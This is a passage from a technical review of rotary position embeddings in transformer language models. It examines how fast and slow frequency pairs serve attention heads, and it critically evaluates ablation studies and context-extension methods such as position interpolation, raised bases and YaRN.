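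Oka and colleagues conclude that pairs slower than the band may contribute little to performance. The experiment removed the rotation but kept the pairs, so it supports only the narrower conclusion that the rotation of these pairs may contribute little. A pair that no longer rotates can still be used to compare a query's content with a key's. The long, slow pairs in Barbero and colleagues' maps may therefore be important for content even if their rotation is unnecessary.

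The test also removed much more rotation from some models than from others. Over 4,096 tokens, the slowest quarter of the pairs turn by at most about 7 degrees in Qwen3 and 12 degrees in Llama 3, so fixing them should make little difference. The slowest tenth in Gemma and Llama 2 turn by up to about 60 degrees, so the small rise in perplexity from fixing them is more informative. Fixing a quarter of the pairs in these two models stopped the band and some faster pairs from rotating, and perplexity rose sharply. This is consistent with Jonasson's finding that the rotation of a long, slow pair can matter at long range.

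Phi-3 is an exception. Oka and colleagues suggest that the cause may be its sparse attention, in which some layers let each token attend to only part of the text. But with Phi-3's base of 1,000,000, the slowest tenth of its pairs turn by only about one degree over 4,096 tokens. Removing such a small rotation should hardly change the logits unless the query and key vectors are extremely long. A difference in how the model's software applies RoPE could also explain the damage.

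Oka and colleagues also tried to predict where the band forms. They assumed that training favours the pair whose cosine varies most over the trained length, which is the pair that makes 0.58 of a turn. The average band was 5 to 10 places slower than predicted in four of the five models, and within one place of the prediction in Phi-3. The trained lengths they list imply that the average bands make between about a tenth and a half of a turn, so all five satisfy Jonasson's condition of less than one turn.

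These ablations test whether a trained model relies on its slow rotations. Barbero and colleagues instead trained new models without slow rotations, which tests whether a model can learn to work without them.

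## What fast and slow rotations do in attention heads

Barbero and colleagues propose that rotation speeds are used unevenly because fast and slow pairs serve different kinds of head. In their account, *positional heads* use fast pairs to attend by offset, regardless of token content, while *semantic heads* use slow pairs to attend by content, largely regardless of offset. This is plausible because moving a key by one place turns the fastest pair by 57 degrees and the slowest, at a base of 10,000, by less than a hundredth of a degree. Maps of query and key lengths cannot confirm it, since a pair with long query and key components may still have little influence on attention. Stronger tests include stopping some pairs from rotating, deleting them, or training models with only certain speeds.

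### Building a previous-token head

Barbero and colleagues build a previous-token head using the earlier construction for arbitrary offsets, turning the key one step forward from the query. All tokens share the same query and key, so a coordinate pair with speed ω adds *s* cos(ω(*r* − 1)) to the logit of a key at offset *r*. Here *s* is the squared length of the query in that pair, divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. For any fixed text length, making the query and key vectors long enough brings the previous token's weight as close to 1 as we like.

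The required length of the vectors depends on the rotation speeds. The table shows how many times more attention the previous token gets than another token, with a total strength of 20 in each column.

| Other token | One pair, speed 1 | One pair, speed 0.01 | Two pairs, speeds 1 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the previous token, on either side | 9,800 | 1.001 | 1,450 |
| 6 places further back | 2.2 | 1.04 | 270,000 |
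| 25 places further back | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.15 |
| 44 places further back | 1.003 | 6.7 | 25,000 |

The pair with speed 1 separates neighbours very well, but it barely distinguishes positions six places apart, where it has nearly completed a turn, or 44 places apart, where it has made almost exactly seven. Adding a pair with speed 0.75 removes both ambiguities but leaves one at 25 places, where the two pairs have made almost four and almost three turns respectively. A reliable head therefore needs several fast pairs. The pair with speed 0.01 hardly separates neighbours at all, and would need a strength of about 184,000 to match the speed-1 pair's factor of 9,800.

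Previous-token heads could also use slow pairs. GPT-2's early previous-token heads use a logit that rises steadily towards the current token, plus a penalty on the current token itself. A rotary pair with speed 0.01 and strength 100 can supply such a slope, about 1 per token, if the key is a quarter turn away from the query. The construction with fast pairs is simpler, though, and needs no penalty.

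Gemma 7B uses fast pairs. Two heads in its first layer have long keys in these pairs; one attends to the current token and the other to the previous one. To see how closely the heads follow the construction, Barbero and colleagues compared their logits with the largest values possible for vectors of the same lengths. In two heads that attend to the current token, the logits mostly reached 70 to 90 per cent of that limit. In the previous-token head they reached only 18 to 45 per cent, so the paper's description of the match as "strikingly similar" is generous for this head. The head still works well. For the seven tokens listed, the previous token's logit was at least 10.6 higher than the current token's, which makes its attention weight at least about 40,000 times as large.

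It is unclear why Gemma has heads that attend to the current token. These heads pass on information that the residual stream already carries, and Barbero and colleagues suggest they may be a quirk of training.

### Why one head needs the rotations

A head with no position encoding cannot reproduce these patterns on its own. Barbero and colleagues prove this with a three-token text, an opening marker followed by the same word twice. Without rotations, the two copies of the word have identical keys, so the last token's query produces the same logit for both. If that logit is 5 and the marker's is 0, each copy gets a weight of 1/(2 + *e*⁻⁵), or 0.498. Neither copy can get more than half of the attention, however high the logit is, but a previous-token head has to give nearly all of it to the first copy.

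The proof assumes that the two copies enter the head as the same vector. That is true in the first layer, where Gemma has such heads, but in later layers the copies can differ because earlier layers have changed them. Kazemnejad and colleagues had already proved that a stack of layers can in principle recover positions from the causal mask. The result therefore applies only to a single head with position-free inputs, and doesn't show that a whole model without position encoding lacks previous-token heads.

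### A head that uses both ends of the range

One head in Gemma 7B fits neither category. When a token follows an apostrophe, as "m" does in "I'm", the head attends to the apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start-of-text marker. The logit is about 7 for an apostrophe directly before the current token, about 2 for the marker, and between about 0 and −12 for other tokens, so the apostrophe gets roughly 150 times the marker's attention weight.

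This head has to detect a particular token and check that it is one place back. According to Barbero and colleagues, the head's fast pairs, which are visibly active, check the position, and a slow band makes the head attend to the marker by default. That band contains the pair described in the previous section, which gives the marker's key a higher score than ordinary keys.

The slow pair's contribution depends on a key's distance as well as on whether the key belongs to the marker, so a single slow pair can both distinguish kinds of token and penalise distance. The pair turns by about 94 degrees over 8,000 tokens, roughly Gemma's trained length. By our calculation from the published vectors, an ordinary key's contribution falls from −85 at short range to −141 at an offset of about 4,500, then recovers to −106 at 8,000. After division by 16, the fall lowers the logit by about 3.5, so this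 pair alone gives an ordinary token 4,500 places back about a thirtieth of the weight of a nearby one. The pair also narrowly meets both of Jonasson's conditions for a rotary offset feature.

### Theorem 6.1 and the limits of a slow channel

If a slow pair compares the content of tokens, its rotation interferes with the comparison, because a matching key rotates out of alignment with the query as the offset grows. At 0.0002 radians per token, a key that matches perfectly at short range points the opposite way from the query after about 15,700 tokens.

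Barbero and colleagues turn this into a theorem, numbered 6.1 in their paper. Suppose a head has a single frequency pair and must give nearly all its attention to a target token wherever that token stands. The theorem says that the head fails in a long enough text. The proof has three steps:

1. A whole number of steps never adds up to an exact number of turns, so over enough offsets the rotation comes arbitrarily close to every angle.
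2. We can therefore move the target to an offset where its logit is negative, and move another token to an offset where its logit is positive.
3. The target no longer has the highest logit, so it gets at most half of the attention.

Without rotation the problem disappears, because the logit of a matching key is the same at every offset.

The theorem assumes a single pair, but Gemma's heads have 128, and many of them would have to fail at the same offset, which could require a far longer text. Barbero and colleagues argue that the single-pair case is still informative because the bands they observe often centre on one speed. The theorem also doesn't give the length at which failure begins, but we can estimate it for the slow pair in the apostrophe head. In texts longer than about 12,000 tokens, this pair would start to favour the most distant ordinary tokens over the opening marker. That is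 only about one and a half times Gemma's trained length, although other pairs might compensate.

### Leaving the slowest pairs unrotated

An obvious remedy is to stop the slowest pairs from rotating. Barbero and colleagues call this *p-RoPE*, where *p* is the fraction of pairs that still rotate. Setting *p* = 1 gives ordinary RoPE, and *p* = 0 gives no position encoding.

They trained two-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch for 10,000 steps on texts of 8,192 tokens. They trained one set on English Wikipedia and the other on FlanV2, a collection of instructions with answers. The table gives perplexity on held-out text. The base is 10,000 unless stated otherwise.

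| Rotation | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| No pairs | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |
| All pairs | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| All pairs, base 500,000 | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |
| All but the slowest quarter | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| All but the fastest quarter | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| Only the fastest quarter | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |

Removing the slowest quarter of the rotations lowered perplexity by 0.5 per cent on Wikipedia and 0.01 per cent on FlanV2. Barbero and colleagues describe this as an improvement, but they report only one figure per set-up and don't show how much results vary between repeated runs. The FlanV2 difference is far too small to be evidence of an improvement. The Wikipedia difference is about as large as the effect of changing the base, which lowered perplexity on one dataset and raised it on the other.

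The table supports quite well the more modest claim that these models do not need the rotation of their slowest pairs. Removing that rotation is a real change to the model, since the fastest of the affected pairs would otherwise make about 1.3 turns over 8,192 tokens. The choice of pairs also matters, as fixing the slowest quarter gave a perplexity 0.4 per cent lower than fixing the fastest quarter on both datasets. The main reason for the change was to make attention to content reliable in texts much longer than 8,192 tokens, which none of these figures measures.

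A later study, *AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), makes the small gain more credible. It compared several encodings in four models with 430 million to 2.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Partial rotation had a lower training loss than full rotation in all four, by 0.006 to 0.012, or roughly 1 per cent in perplexity. Average accuracy on seven standard tests rose in two models and fell in the other two. Partial rotation thus seems to improve text prediction slightly, with no clear effect on what the models can do.

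Developers left some coordinates unrotated before there was a theoretical reason to do so. Barbero and colleagues point to GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022, and DeepSeek-V2, from 2024. Phi-1 is another example. This older practice usually spreads the full range of speeds over the rotated coordinates, whereas p-RoPE removes the slowest speeds. In the two-billion-parameter comparison, the older version's perplexities of 4.4537 and 6.4562 were slightly worse than p-RoPE's, but the gaps are again too small to settle which is better.

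A model can also leave out the rotation in whole layers. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which attention without position encoding put more weight on a relevant fact hidden in a long text than rotary attention did. Alternating the two kinds of layer gave better results, particularly in question answering. Kimi K3, which is partly recurrent, has no explicit position encoding in any attention layer.

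### Sorting heads by swapping tokens

So far, "positional" and "semantic" have described patterns that a person recognises in a plot. Urrutia and colleagues instead use a test that keeps the query fixed and reorders the key vectors before it. The head acts *positionally* on that input if the logit at each position stays the same whichever key is there, and *symbolically* if each key's logit stays the same wherever the key is moved. "Symbolic" here means much the same as "semantic", but doesn't imply that the head responds to meaning.

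A head can satisfy both definitions only if all its logits are equal. Suppose key A, at place 1, has a logit of 3 and key B, at place 2, has a logit of 1. After a swap, a positional head gives B a logit of 3, because B is now at place 1. A symbolic head still gives B a logit of 1. Urrutia and colleagues prove a version for heads that come close to both:

Var(λ) ≤ (‖δ_pos‖² + ‖δ_sym‖²) / ((*n* − 1)! (*n* − 1)).

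λ is the list of logits for the *n* − 1 keys before the query. The two δ terms are lists of how far the head departs from each definition, for every reordering and every place. The divisor is the number of entries in each list, so the right-hand side is the sum of two average squared departures. If both averages are small, the logits are nearly equal and attention is nearly uniform.

To score real heads, they gave models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families a list of 256 sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. They then swapped pairs of sentences and checked whether the average attention on each sentence stayed at the same position or moved with the sentence. In a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, early layers were more positional and late layers were more symbolic.

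They also scored each frequency pair as if it were a separate head. Slow pairs behaved symbolically and moderately fast pairs positionally, consistent with the proposed division of labour. The fastest pairs scored high on both measures, which means their attention was nearly uniform. This seems to conflict with Gemma 7B, where previous-token heads use the fastest pairs, but the method may explain the difference. The fastest pair makes a full turn in 6.3 tokens, about the length of one of these sentences, so averaging over a sentence would hide a pattern that picks out single tokens.

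### The useful speed depends on the distance

Scores for trained models show only correlations, so Urrutia and colleagues also trained one-layer models with a single head and a single frequency pair, and varied the pair's speed. One task was to output the symbol at a numbered position. The other was to find an earlier occurrence of a given symbol and output the number attached to it. Models with slow pairs failed at the first task, and models with fast pairs failed at the second. Because only the speed changed, these results are causal evidence, though for very small models.

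A third task combined the two: the model had to output the number attached to the *last* occurrence of a repeated symbol. This requires both a token's identity and its position, as in the apostrophe head. One pair was not enough, but a head with one unrotated pair and one rotating pair could solve the task if the second pair did not rotate too fast.

When the pair was too slow for the position task, accuracy was worst for answers in the middle of the text. A slow pair places all the positions on a short arc, so a position in the middle is easily confused with neighbours on both sides, while one at the end has neighbours on only one side. Urrutia and colleagues note the resemblance to "lost in the middle", the tendency of language models to miss facts halfway through a long text. The resemblance alone doesn't show that rotations cause that problem in full-sized models.

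"Fast" is relative in these experiments. In the theoretical solution to the position task, a pair can rotate by at most 2π/*n* radians per token in a text of *n* tokens, because a faster pair would give several positions the same angle. For 100 tokens, the limit is 0.063 radians per token, one sixteenth of RoPE's top speed. A pair that rotates too slowly to pick out the previous token may still be suited to distinguishing the beginning of a paragraph from its end.

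Wang and colleagues found the same dependence in their work on AdaRoPE. They trained a one-head model to decide whether a special token lay inside a window of positions, and varied the window's width. The model used slower pairs for wider windows. With a window of 32 tokens and four frequency pairs, it relied mainly on the second pair. At the usual base, this pair has a speed of 0.1 and a wavelength of 63 tokens, so the positive half of its wave is almost exactly as long as the window. Although the task is purely positional, the useful speed varies widely with the distance the head has to resolve.

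### Deleting slow pairs from retrieval heads

If slow pairs can also carry position, a head's dependence on them doesn't show what it uses them for. This problem affects the most direct test in full-sized models. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) studied *retrieval heads*, which copy a needed item from far back in the text. The models had to find a random five-character passphrase hidden in a book passage. In OLMo-2 7B, an open model, switching off the 87 heads identified as retrieval heads reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to zero, while switching off 87 other heads had no effect.

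The main experiment compared two ways of identifying the coordinates that matter, by rotation speed and by norm, which is the total size of the query weights that produce a coordinate. Bayram set 16 of the 128 coordinates to zero in each of the 30 strongest retrieval heads, using texts of 4,096 tokens.

| Coordinates set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 16 with the largest norms | 100% |
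| 16 with the smallest norms | 98.5% |
| 16 at random | 100% |
| 16 fastest | 100% |
| 16 slowest | 88.5% |
| 16 slowest, in other heads of the same layers | 100% |

Accuracy was 17.5 per cent with the 32 slowest coordinates set to zero, and 98 per cent with 32 randomly chosen coordinates set to zero. Qwen2.5 7B was more sensitive, and its accuracy fell to about 31 per cent with only the 16 slowest set to zero. All five models in the study, from four families, got worse without their slowest coordinates. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by only 0.9 per cent in OLMo-2 but by 10 per cent in Qwen2.5, so the slowest coordinates in Qwen2.5 matter for more than retrieval.

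Bayram measured the norms of query weights, so the result does not directly cover the lengths of queries and keys in a running model, which Barbero and colleagues mapped.

The damage from setting OLMo-2's slowest coordinates to zero more likely comes from losing their comparison of content than from losing information about position over long distances, which is Bayram's explanation. The model has a base of 500,000, so its 16 slowest coordinates form eight pairs that turn by at most 2.4 degrees over 4,096 tokens. Even the slowest 32 coordinates turn by no more than about 12 degrees. Unless the vectors are extremely long, such small rotations carry very little information about a token's position.

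This reading fits the other experiments. When Oka and colleagues stopped the slowest quarter of the pairs from rotating in Llama 3, which has the same rotary base as OLMo-2, perplexity did not change. The p-RoPE models also did well without rotation in their slowest pairs. Models seem to need these pairs but not their rotation. Stopping the rotation in retrieval heads alone, while keeping the coordinates, would test this directly.

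Other reasons for caution are that the study has one author, nobody has yet replicated it, and it covers a single artificial task. The results also depend on identifying the right heads. In Mistral 7B, deleting slow coordinates from the supposed non-retrieval heads also destroyed accuracy until Bayram used a stricter method to find retrieval heads. Chiang and Yogatama (2025) had earlier found that masking slow coordinates in retrieval heads made models worse at answering questions about long texts, which supports the main finding.

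### A few pairs can predict where a head attends

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FASA*, wanted to speed up text generation by computing full attention only for the tokens likely to matter. For each frequency pair in a head, they ranked the earlier tokens by that pair's contribution alone and compared the top of the list with the tokens the head actually attended to most.

Across ten models, about 90 per cent or more of individual pairs shared less than 15 per cent of their top tokens with the full head, and under 1 per cent shared more than 40 per cent. Small groups of pairs did much better. The best eight of 64 pairs identified about 49 per cent of a head's top 256 tokens, and the best 16 identified about 60 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent for random tokens.

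FASA uses a quarter of the pairs to pick 256 tokens, then applies ordinary attention, with all the pairs, to those tokens. On a set of long-text tasks, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 47.9 with this method and 47.8 with full attention. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 41.5 with FASA and 42.2 with full attention.

The experiment shows that a few pairs determine much of where a head attends. It is weaker evidence that those pairs are semantic, although Wang and colleagues call them "contextual" and assign positional patterns to the rest. Their method selects pairs by agreement with the full head, whether the head responds to meaning or position. In a previous-token head, a pair that favours nearby tokens would also score well. The pairs chosen on different tasks mostly overlapped by 65 to 98 per cent, so their roles are fairly stable, but this doesn't rule out positional roles.

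### Giving each head its own speeds

If heads need different rotation speeds, giving them all the same fixed set should waste some of their coordinates. AdaRoPE lets each head learn its own speeds, along with a factor that makes its attention sharper or flatter as the text gets longer. Heads that share the same keys also share their speeds. The learned speeds were generally slower in deeper layers, which agrees with the shift from positional to symbolic heads in Gemma 2.

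Wang and colleagues tested the parts of AdaRoPE separately in a model with 430 million parameters.

| Encoding | Training loss | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoPE | 2.692 | 50.65% |
| Slowest pairs unrotated | 2.686 | 51.17% |
| Learned speeds, the same for all heads, with sharpening | 2.685 | 50.90% |
| Learned speeds for each head, no sharpening | 2.683 | 50.77% |
| Learned speeds for each head, with sharpening | 2.663 | 51.23% |

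Making the heads share one set of learned speeds eliminated most of the improvement in loss, which supports the idea that different heads need different speeds. But removing the sharpening factor eliminated just as much of the improvement, so separate speeds were not enough by themselves.

The results from the three other models are weaker evidence that each head needs its own set. In those models, AdaRoPE's loss was only 0.001 to 0.003 lower than with the simpler method, which leaves the slowest pairs unrotated. Its average accuracy was 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points higher, but the sharpening factor may account for part of that gain, and Wang and colleagues ran the separate tests only in the smaller LLaMA-style model.

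## What each encoding does beyond the trained length

A model trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens may later receive one of 10,000. Some position encodings have no values for the new positions, while others supply values that the model was not trained on.

### A learned table runs out of rows

GPT-2's table of learned position embeddings has 1,024 rows, so the model has no vector to add to the 1,025th token. For this reason, *Train Short, Test Long* (2021), the paper that introduced ALiBi, describes learned position embeddings as unable to extrapolate.

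Because the rows follow a curve, we could fit a generalised helix to them and calculate the missing vectors. Nobody seems to have published a test of this. Yedidia's post, *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, and the comments under it cover only the existing rows. One problem is that the top three components leave about a tenth of the table's variance unexplained, so the new vectors would lack whatever the other directions contribute. If the curve is mostly circular, the new vectors would also be close to those of earlier positions, and heads could fail to distinguish them. If it drifts, the new vectors would be unlike any in training.

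Stretching the existing curve works better than continuing it. In *Extending Input Contexts of Language Models through Training on Segmented Sequences*, Karypis, McAuley and Karypis (2023) enlarged GPT-2's position table by linear interpolation. In a table stretched fivefold, new position 12 falls at old position 2.4, so its vector is 0.6 times row 2 plus 0.4 times row 3. They first trained the model on scientific papers at its original length to adapt it to the subject. The stretched table then worked well on papers up to at least 5,120 tokens, five times the trained length, without training on long inputs.

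Yedidia's flattening experiment makes this less surprising. GPT-2 small kept neighbouring words in order even when ten positions shared one vector, so it should also work when neighbouring positions are five times closer together. The repair need not worsen results on short inputs, because the model can keep using its original table for them.

### Sinusoids reach new combinations of angles

The sinusoidal formula gives a vector for every position, and Vaswani and colleagues hoped this would help with sequences longer than those in training. According to Karypis and colleagues, *Train Short, Test Long* found that it did not.

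A small example shows one reason. Suppose an encoding has two circles, one that completes a turn every 7 positions and another every 10, and the model trains on positions 0 to 9, which cover every step on both circles. At position 12, the first circle is at step 5 and the second is at step 2. Both angles occurred in training, but never together, because the first circle was at step 5 only at position 5, where the second was also at step 5.

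New combinations of angles can be harmful because training only requires a head's matrix *M* to work at the positions in the training data. They would be harmless if *M* treated all positions alike, as a rotation would. The parts of the logit that mix position with content also depend on absolute position, so they too can take new values. With 512 coordinates and a trained length of 1,024, some individual angles are also new, since 114 of the 256 coordinate pairs do not complete a turn within that length.

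Encodings that add a number to each logit use no angles, so angles can't cause errors beyond the trained length. *Train Short, Test Long* reports that T5's learned numbers extrapolate, but that the model is slow to train. During training, a T5-style model processed 14,400 words per second on 512-token texts, while a sinusoidal model processed 28,500 on 1,024-token texts, so training on shorter texts saved no time.

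### The 18 slow pairs of Llama 2

RoPE fails beyond the trained length even though the logit depends on the offset and most offsets in a long text are familiar. At position 5,000, only about 900 offsets are new to a model with a trained length of 4,096. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, measured a perplexity of 7.20 for LLaMA 7B on books at its trained length of 2,048 tokens, and over 1,000 at 4,096. They also point out that such a model can't answer a question at position 3,000 even if the evidence is only 100 tokens back, at position 2,900. Unfamiliar offsets can cause this because, in the softmax, a few distant keys with very high logits take attention away from every nearby token.

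The slow pairs probably produce those logits. Llama 2 has 128 coordinates per head, a base of 10,000 and a trained length of 4,096. Pair *m* completes a turn in training if its wavelength, 2π × 10,000^(*m*/64), is at most 4,096, which means *m* ≤ 64 × log(4,096/2π) / log(10,000) ≈ 45.03. So 46 of the 64 pairs (0 to 45) complete a turn, and the 18 slower pairs do not.

| Pair | Wavelength | Turned after 4,096 tokens | Turned after 8,192 tokens |
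|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 4,080 | 361° | 723° |
| 46 | 4,712 | 313° | 626° |
| 54 | 14,900 | 99° | 198° |
| 63 | 54,410 | 27° | 54° |

Pair 45 already turns through every angle during training, so longer texts only repeat those angles. Pair 63 turns by at most 27 degrees in training, so offsets beyond 4,096 take it to new angles until it completes a full turn.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation*, call the boundary the *critical dimension*. For Llama 2 it is 92, the number of coordinates in 46 pairs. When they capped the position index at 4,096 for the last 36 coordinates of Llama 2 7B, which lie beyond this boundary, attention scores varied much less and the model handled long texts better. When they removed those coordinates and fine-tuned the model, it extrapolated beyond 20,000 tokens, much further than after fine-tuning alone. The survey *Thus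 Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025) accepts the critical dimension but considers another part of the theory mistaken.

New angles can produce very large logits because training constrains only the sum of the pairs' contributions, and only at the offsets it covers. Suppose the slowest pair contributes 100 times its cosine to a logit and the next slowest contributes −100 times its cosine. The two nearly cancel at short range and add only 0.9 at an offset of 2,048. At 8,192 they add 12.5, which multiplies a key's attention weight by about 250,000. Chen and colleagues fitted sums of RoPE's waves to random values between −1 and 1 over 2,048 offsets and found that the fitted curves could exceed 8,000 beyond those offsets. Because the values were random, this shows that RoPE allows such growth but doesn't show that it occurs in LLaMA's heads.

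Qiao and colleagues instead attribute the instability mainly to the fast pairs, whose angles wrap round many times. New combinations of fast angles do occur, but Liu and colleagues removed much of the instability without changing the fast pairs, so the slow pairs seem to matter more.

Models with no position encoding can fail in a similar way. Dong and colleagues found that positional vectors beyond the trained length make the attention distribution collapse. Their interpolated vectors, described earlier, prevent this by stretching the part of the curve that lies within the trained length.

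### Squeezing positions into the trained range

*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) groups methods for extending context by whether they reuse positions seen in training, insert new ones between them, or simulate long texts during training. *Position interpolation*, proposed by Chen and colleagues, takes the second approach. To extend a model from *L* to *sL* tokens, it divides every position by *s* before computing the rotations. The queries and keys still rotate around the same circles, but each step is *s* times smaller, so no angle exceeds those in training.

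Chen and colleagues proved that the logit at an in-between position differs from a linear interpolation of its neighbours' logits by at most *d*/295 times the largest product of a query pair and a key pair, where *d* is the number of coordinates. The comparable bound for extrapolation is about 600 times larger. Both bounds describe worst cases, so the ratio is a poor guide to typical errors.

The smaller steps disrupt heads that rely on fast pairs. For example, the previous-token head built from a single pair with speed 1 has its keys turned forward by one radian. With *s* = 8, the pair needs eight tokens to turn that far, so the head now favours the token eight places back. Its peak is also much flatter. With a strength of 20, the best token gets only 1.17 times as much attention as its neighbours, down from 9,800 times.

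With position interpolation alone, LLaMA 7B had a perplexity on books of 16.10 at 8,192 tokens and 112.13 at 16,384. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, these figures fell to 6.95 and 6.83. The longest version reached 32,768 tokens, sixteen times the trained length, with a perplexity of 6.77. Without interpolation, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on long texts increased the distance from which the model could retrieve a hidden number from 2,048 tokens to only 2,560.

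The extended models did worse on short inputs, especially those with the longest context windows. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, LLaMA 7B's accuracy was 76.1 per cent before the change, 73.2 per cent in the 8,192-token version and 64.7 per cent in the 32,768-token version. Losses on other tests were smaller. Chen and colleagues suggest that BoolQ needs close attention to word order, which is consistent with the damage to fast pairs.

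### Raising or lowering the base

Raising RoPE's base protects local word order better because it leaves the fastest pair unchanged. One version, *NTK-aware scaling*, which began as a Reddit post, chooses the base that slows the slowest pair by exactly *s*. For an eightfold extension of a model with 128 coordinates per head, the new base is about 83,000. The table compares it with two other methods, the last of which is described in the next subsection. Each entry is a pair's new speed as a fraction of its old speed.

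| Pair | Position interpolation | Raised base | By wavelength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.125 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 46 | 0.125 | 0.22 | 0.125 |
| 63 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Raising the base does not slow some of the slow pairs enough to keep them within the angles they reached in training. At the new maximum of 32,768 tokens, pair 54 turns by 133 degrees, compared with at most 99 degrees in training.

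The same reasoning gives a limit for any base. Of the 18 slow pairs, pair 46 slows down least, so it is the first to reach angles not seen in training. Liu and colleagues predict that a model fine-tuned at its original length works up to pair 46's new wavelength, which is 2π × base^(92/128) for Llama 2. For a base of 1,000,000, this is about 129,000 tokens. This estimate is slightly high, because pair 46 turned by only 313 degrees in training and would reach new angles from about 112,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B worked beyond 100,000 tokens after fine-tuning with this base on texts of only 4,096 tokens.

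More surprisingly, lowering the base also helps. With a base of 500, even the slowest of the 64 pairs completes a turn within 4,096 tokens. As Liu and colleagues reduced the base, the gains grew at about 2,608, 1,304 and 652, where the slowest pair covers a quarter, a half and all of a turn in training. This is good evidence for the explanation based on angles.

They also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 16,000-token texts, once with a very high base and once with a very low one, and measured perplexity on books.

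| Base | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 | 512,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 7.07 | 76.82 | 1,755.87 | 4,914.81 |
| 500 | 9.49 | 12.41 | 23.99 | 51.28 |
| 500, with log-scaled attention | 9.13 | 10.01 | 12.07 | 19.07 |

The high base is better than the low one up to its limit, including at 128,000 tokens, where both still work. Past that limit it fails abruptly, which the low base does not do. Developers have mostly chosen high bases, as in Llama 3 and in Code Llama, which used 1,000,000 in 2023.

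### Treating pairs by wavelength

*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) sets how much to slow each pair's rotation separately. A pair that makes more than 32 turns within the trained length keeps its speed, because it distinguishes nearby tokens and has passed through every angle many times. A pair that makes less than one turn slows by the full factor *s*, as in position interpolation. Pairs in between slow by an intermediate amount.

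They also presume, without testing it, that the slowest pairs carry absolute position. A pair that never completes a turn has a different angle for every offset from the first token, so a model could use it to work out each token's position. This would help explain why a relative encoding like RoPE has trouble with absolute length.

YaRN also multiplies all logits by (0.1 ln *s* + 1)², which sharpens attention. For *s* = 32, the factor is about 1.8.

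With both changes, Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2 7B from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens, using 600 steps of fine-tuning on texts half the new length. Perplexity on ten long mathematical documents fell from 3.56 with 8,192 tokens of context to 2.37 with 131,072. Performance on short inputs changed little. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 43.8 to 41.7 per cent, while accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, rose from 77.8 to 78.4.

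Peng and colleagues compared the methods directly on the older LLaMA 7B and found larger losses. They extended its context from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens with each method, using 400 steps of fine-tuning each time.

| Method | ARC-Challenge (science questions) | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.0% | 77.8% | 35.7% |
| Position interpolation | 44.8% | 70.2% | 25.9% |
| Raised base | 47.4% | 73.9% | 27.7% |
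| By wavelength, without sharpening | 48.5% | 76.6% | 32.7% |
| YaRN | 48.1% | 77.2% | 30.0% |

Position interpolation lowered the MMLU score almost to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The methods that spare the fast pairs did better, as we would expect if interpolation mainly harms the model's ability to track local word order. *Dynamic scaling*, used in an early version of Qwen, also protects short inputs. It adjusts *s* to the current length, so the encoding stays the same until the text exceeds the trained length.

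YaRN works less well without fine-tuning on long texts. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, compared it with cutting off the start of the text to fit the trained length. On texts up to twice that length, both methods kept perplexity steady but failed to retrieve facts from far back. Perplexity is therefore a poor test of whether a model uses its whole input, since nearby words are enough to predict most tokens.

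Gelberg and colleagues consider this failure inevitable. To keep slow pairs within the angles seen in training, any rescaling must slow them by at least *s*, which shifts attention in the heads that compare content over long distances. But when Oka and colleagues stopped Llama 3's slowest pairs from rotating, the model lost nothing at 4,096 tokens, so slowing those pairs may do little harm. Pairs near the critical dimension, which turn much further, are a more likely cause.

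Qiao and colleagues reported in 2025 that commercial systems usually extend the input length late in pretraining and then fine-tune with YaRN or an adjusted base. They also found that extension works less well in models whose weights have been rounded to save memory. With *s* = 8, the full-precision Llama 2 7B stayed stable on long reports under both YaRN and NTK-aware scaling. The rounded versions got much worse with YaRN, and their perplexity exceeded 100 with NTK-aware scaling or position interpolation.

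### Training on random positions

We can prepare a model for other lengths by varying the positions during training, rather than repairing it afterwards. Karypis and colleagues cut segments from long texts, joined them into short inputs and kept each token's original position number, so the model learns about distant positions without processing long inputs. For learned position tables, they report that this method reached 87 per cent of the performance of training on texts twice as long, with no extra memory.

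That method still fixes a maximum length in advance. In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) avoid this limit by giving every text positions between 0 and 1,000. For each training text, they draw one random number per token, sort the numbers and use them as positions. A four-token text might have positions 110, 420, 470 and 900. At test time the positions are evenly spaced, so eight tokens have positions 62.5, 187.5 and so on. In a longer text, the positions are closer together but stay within the same range.

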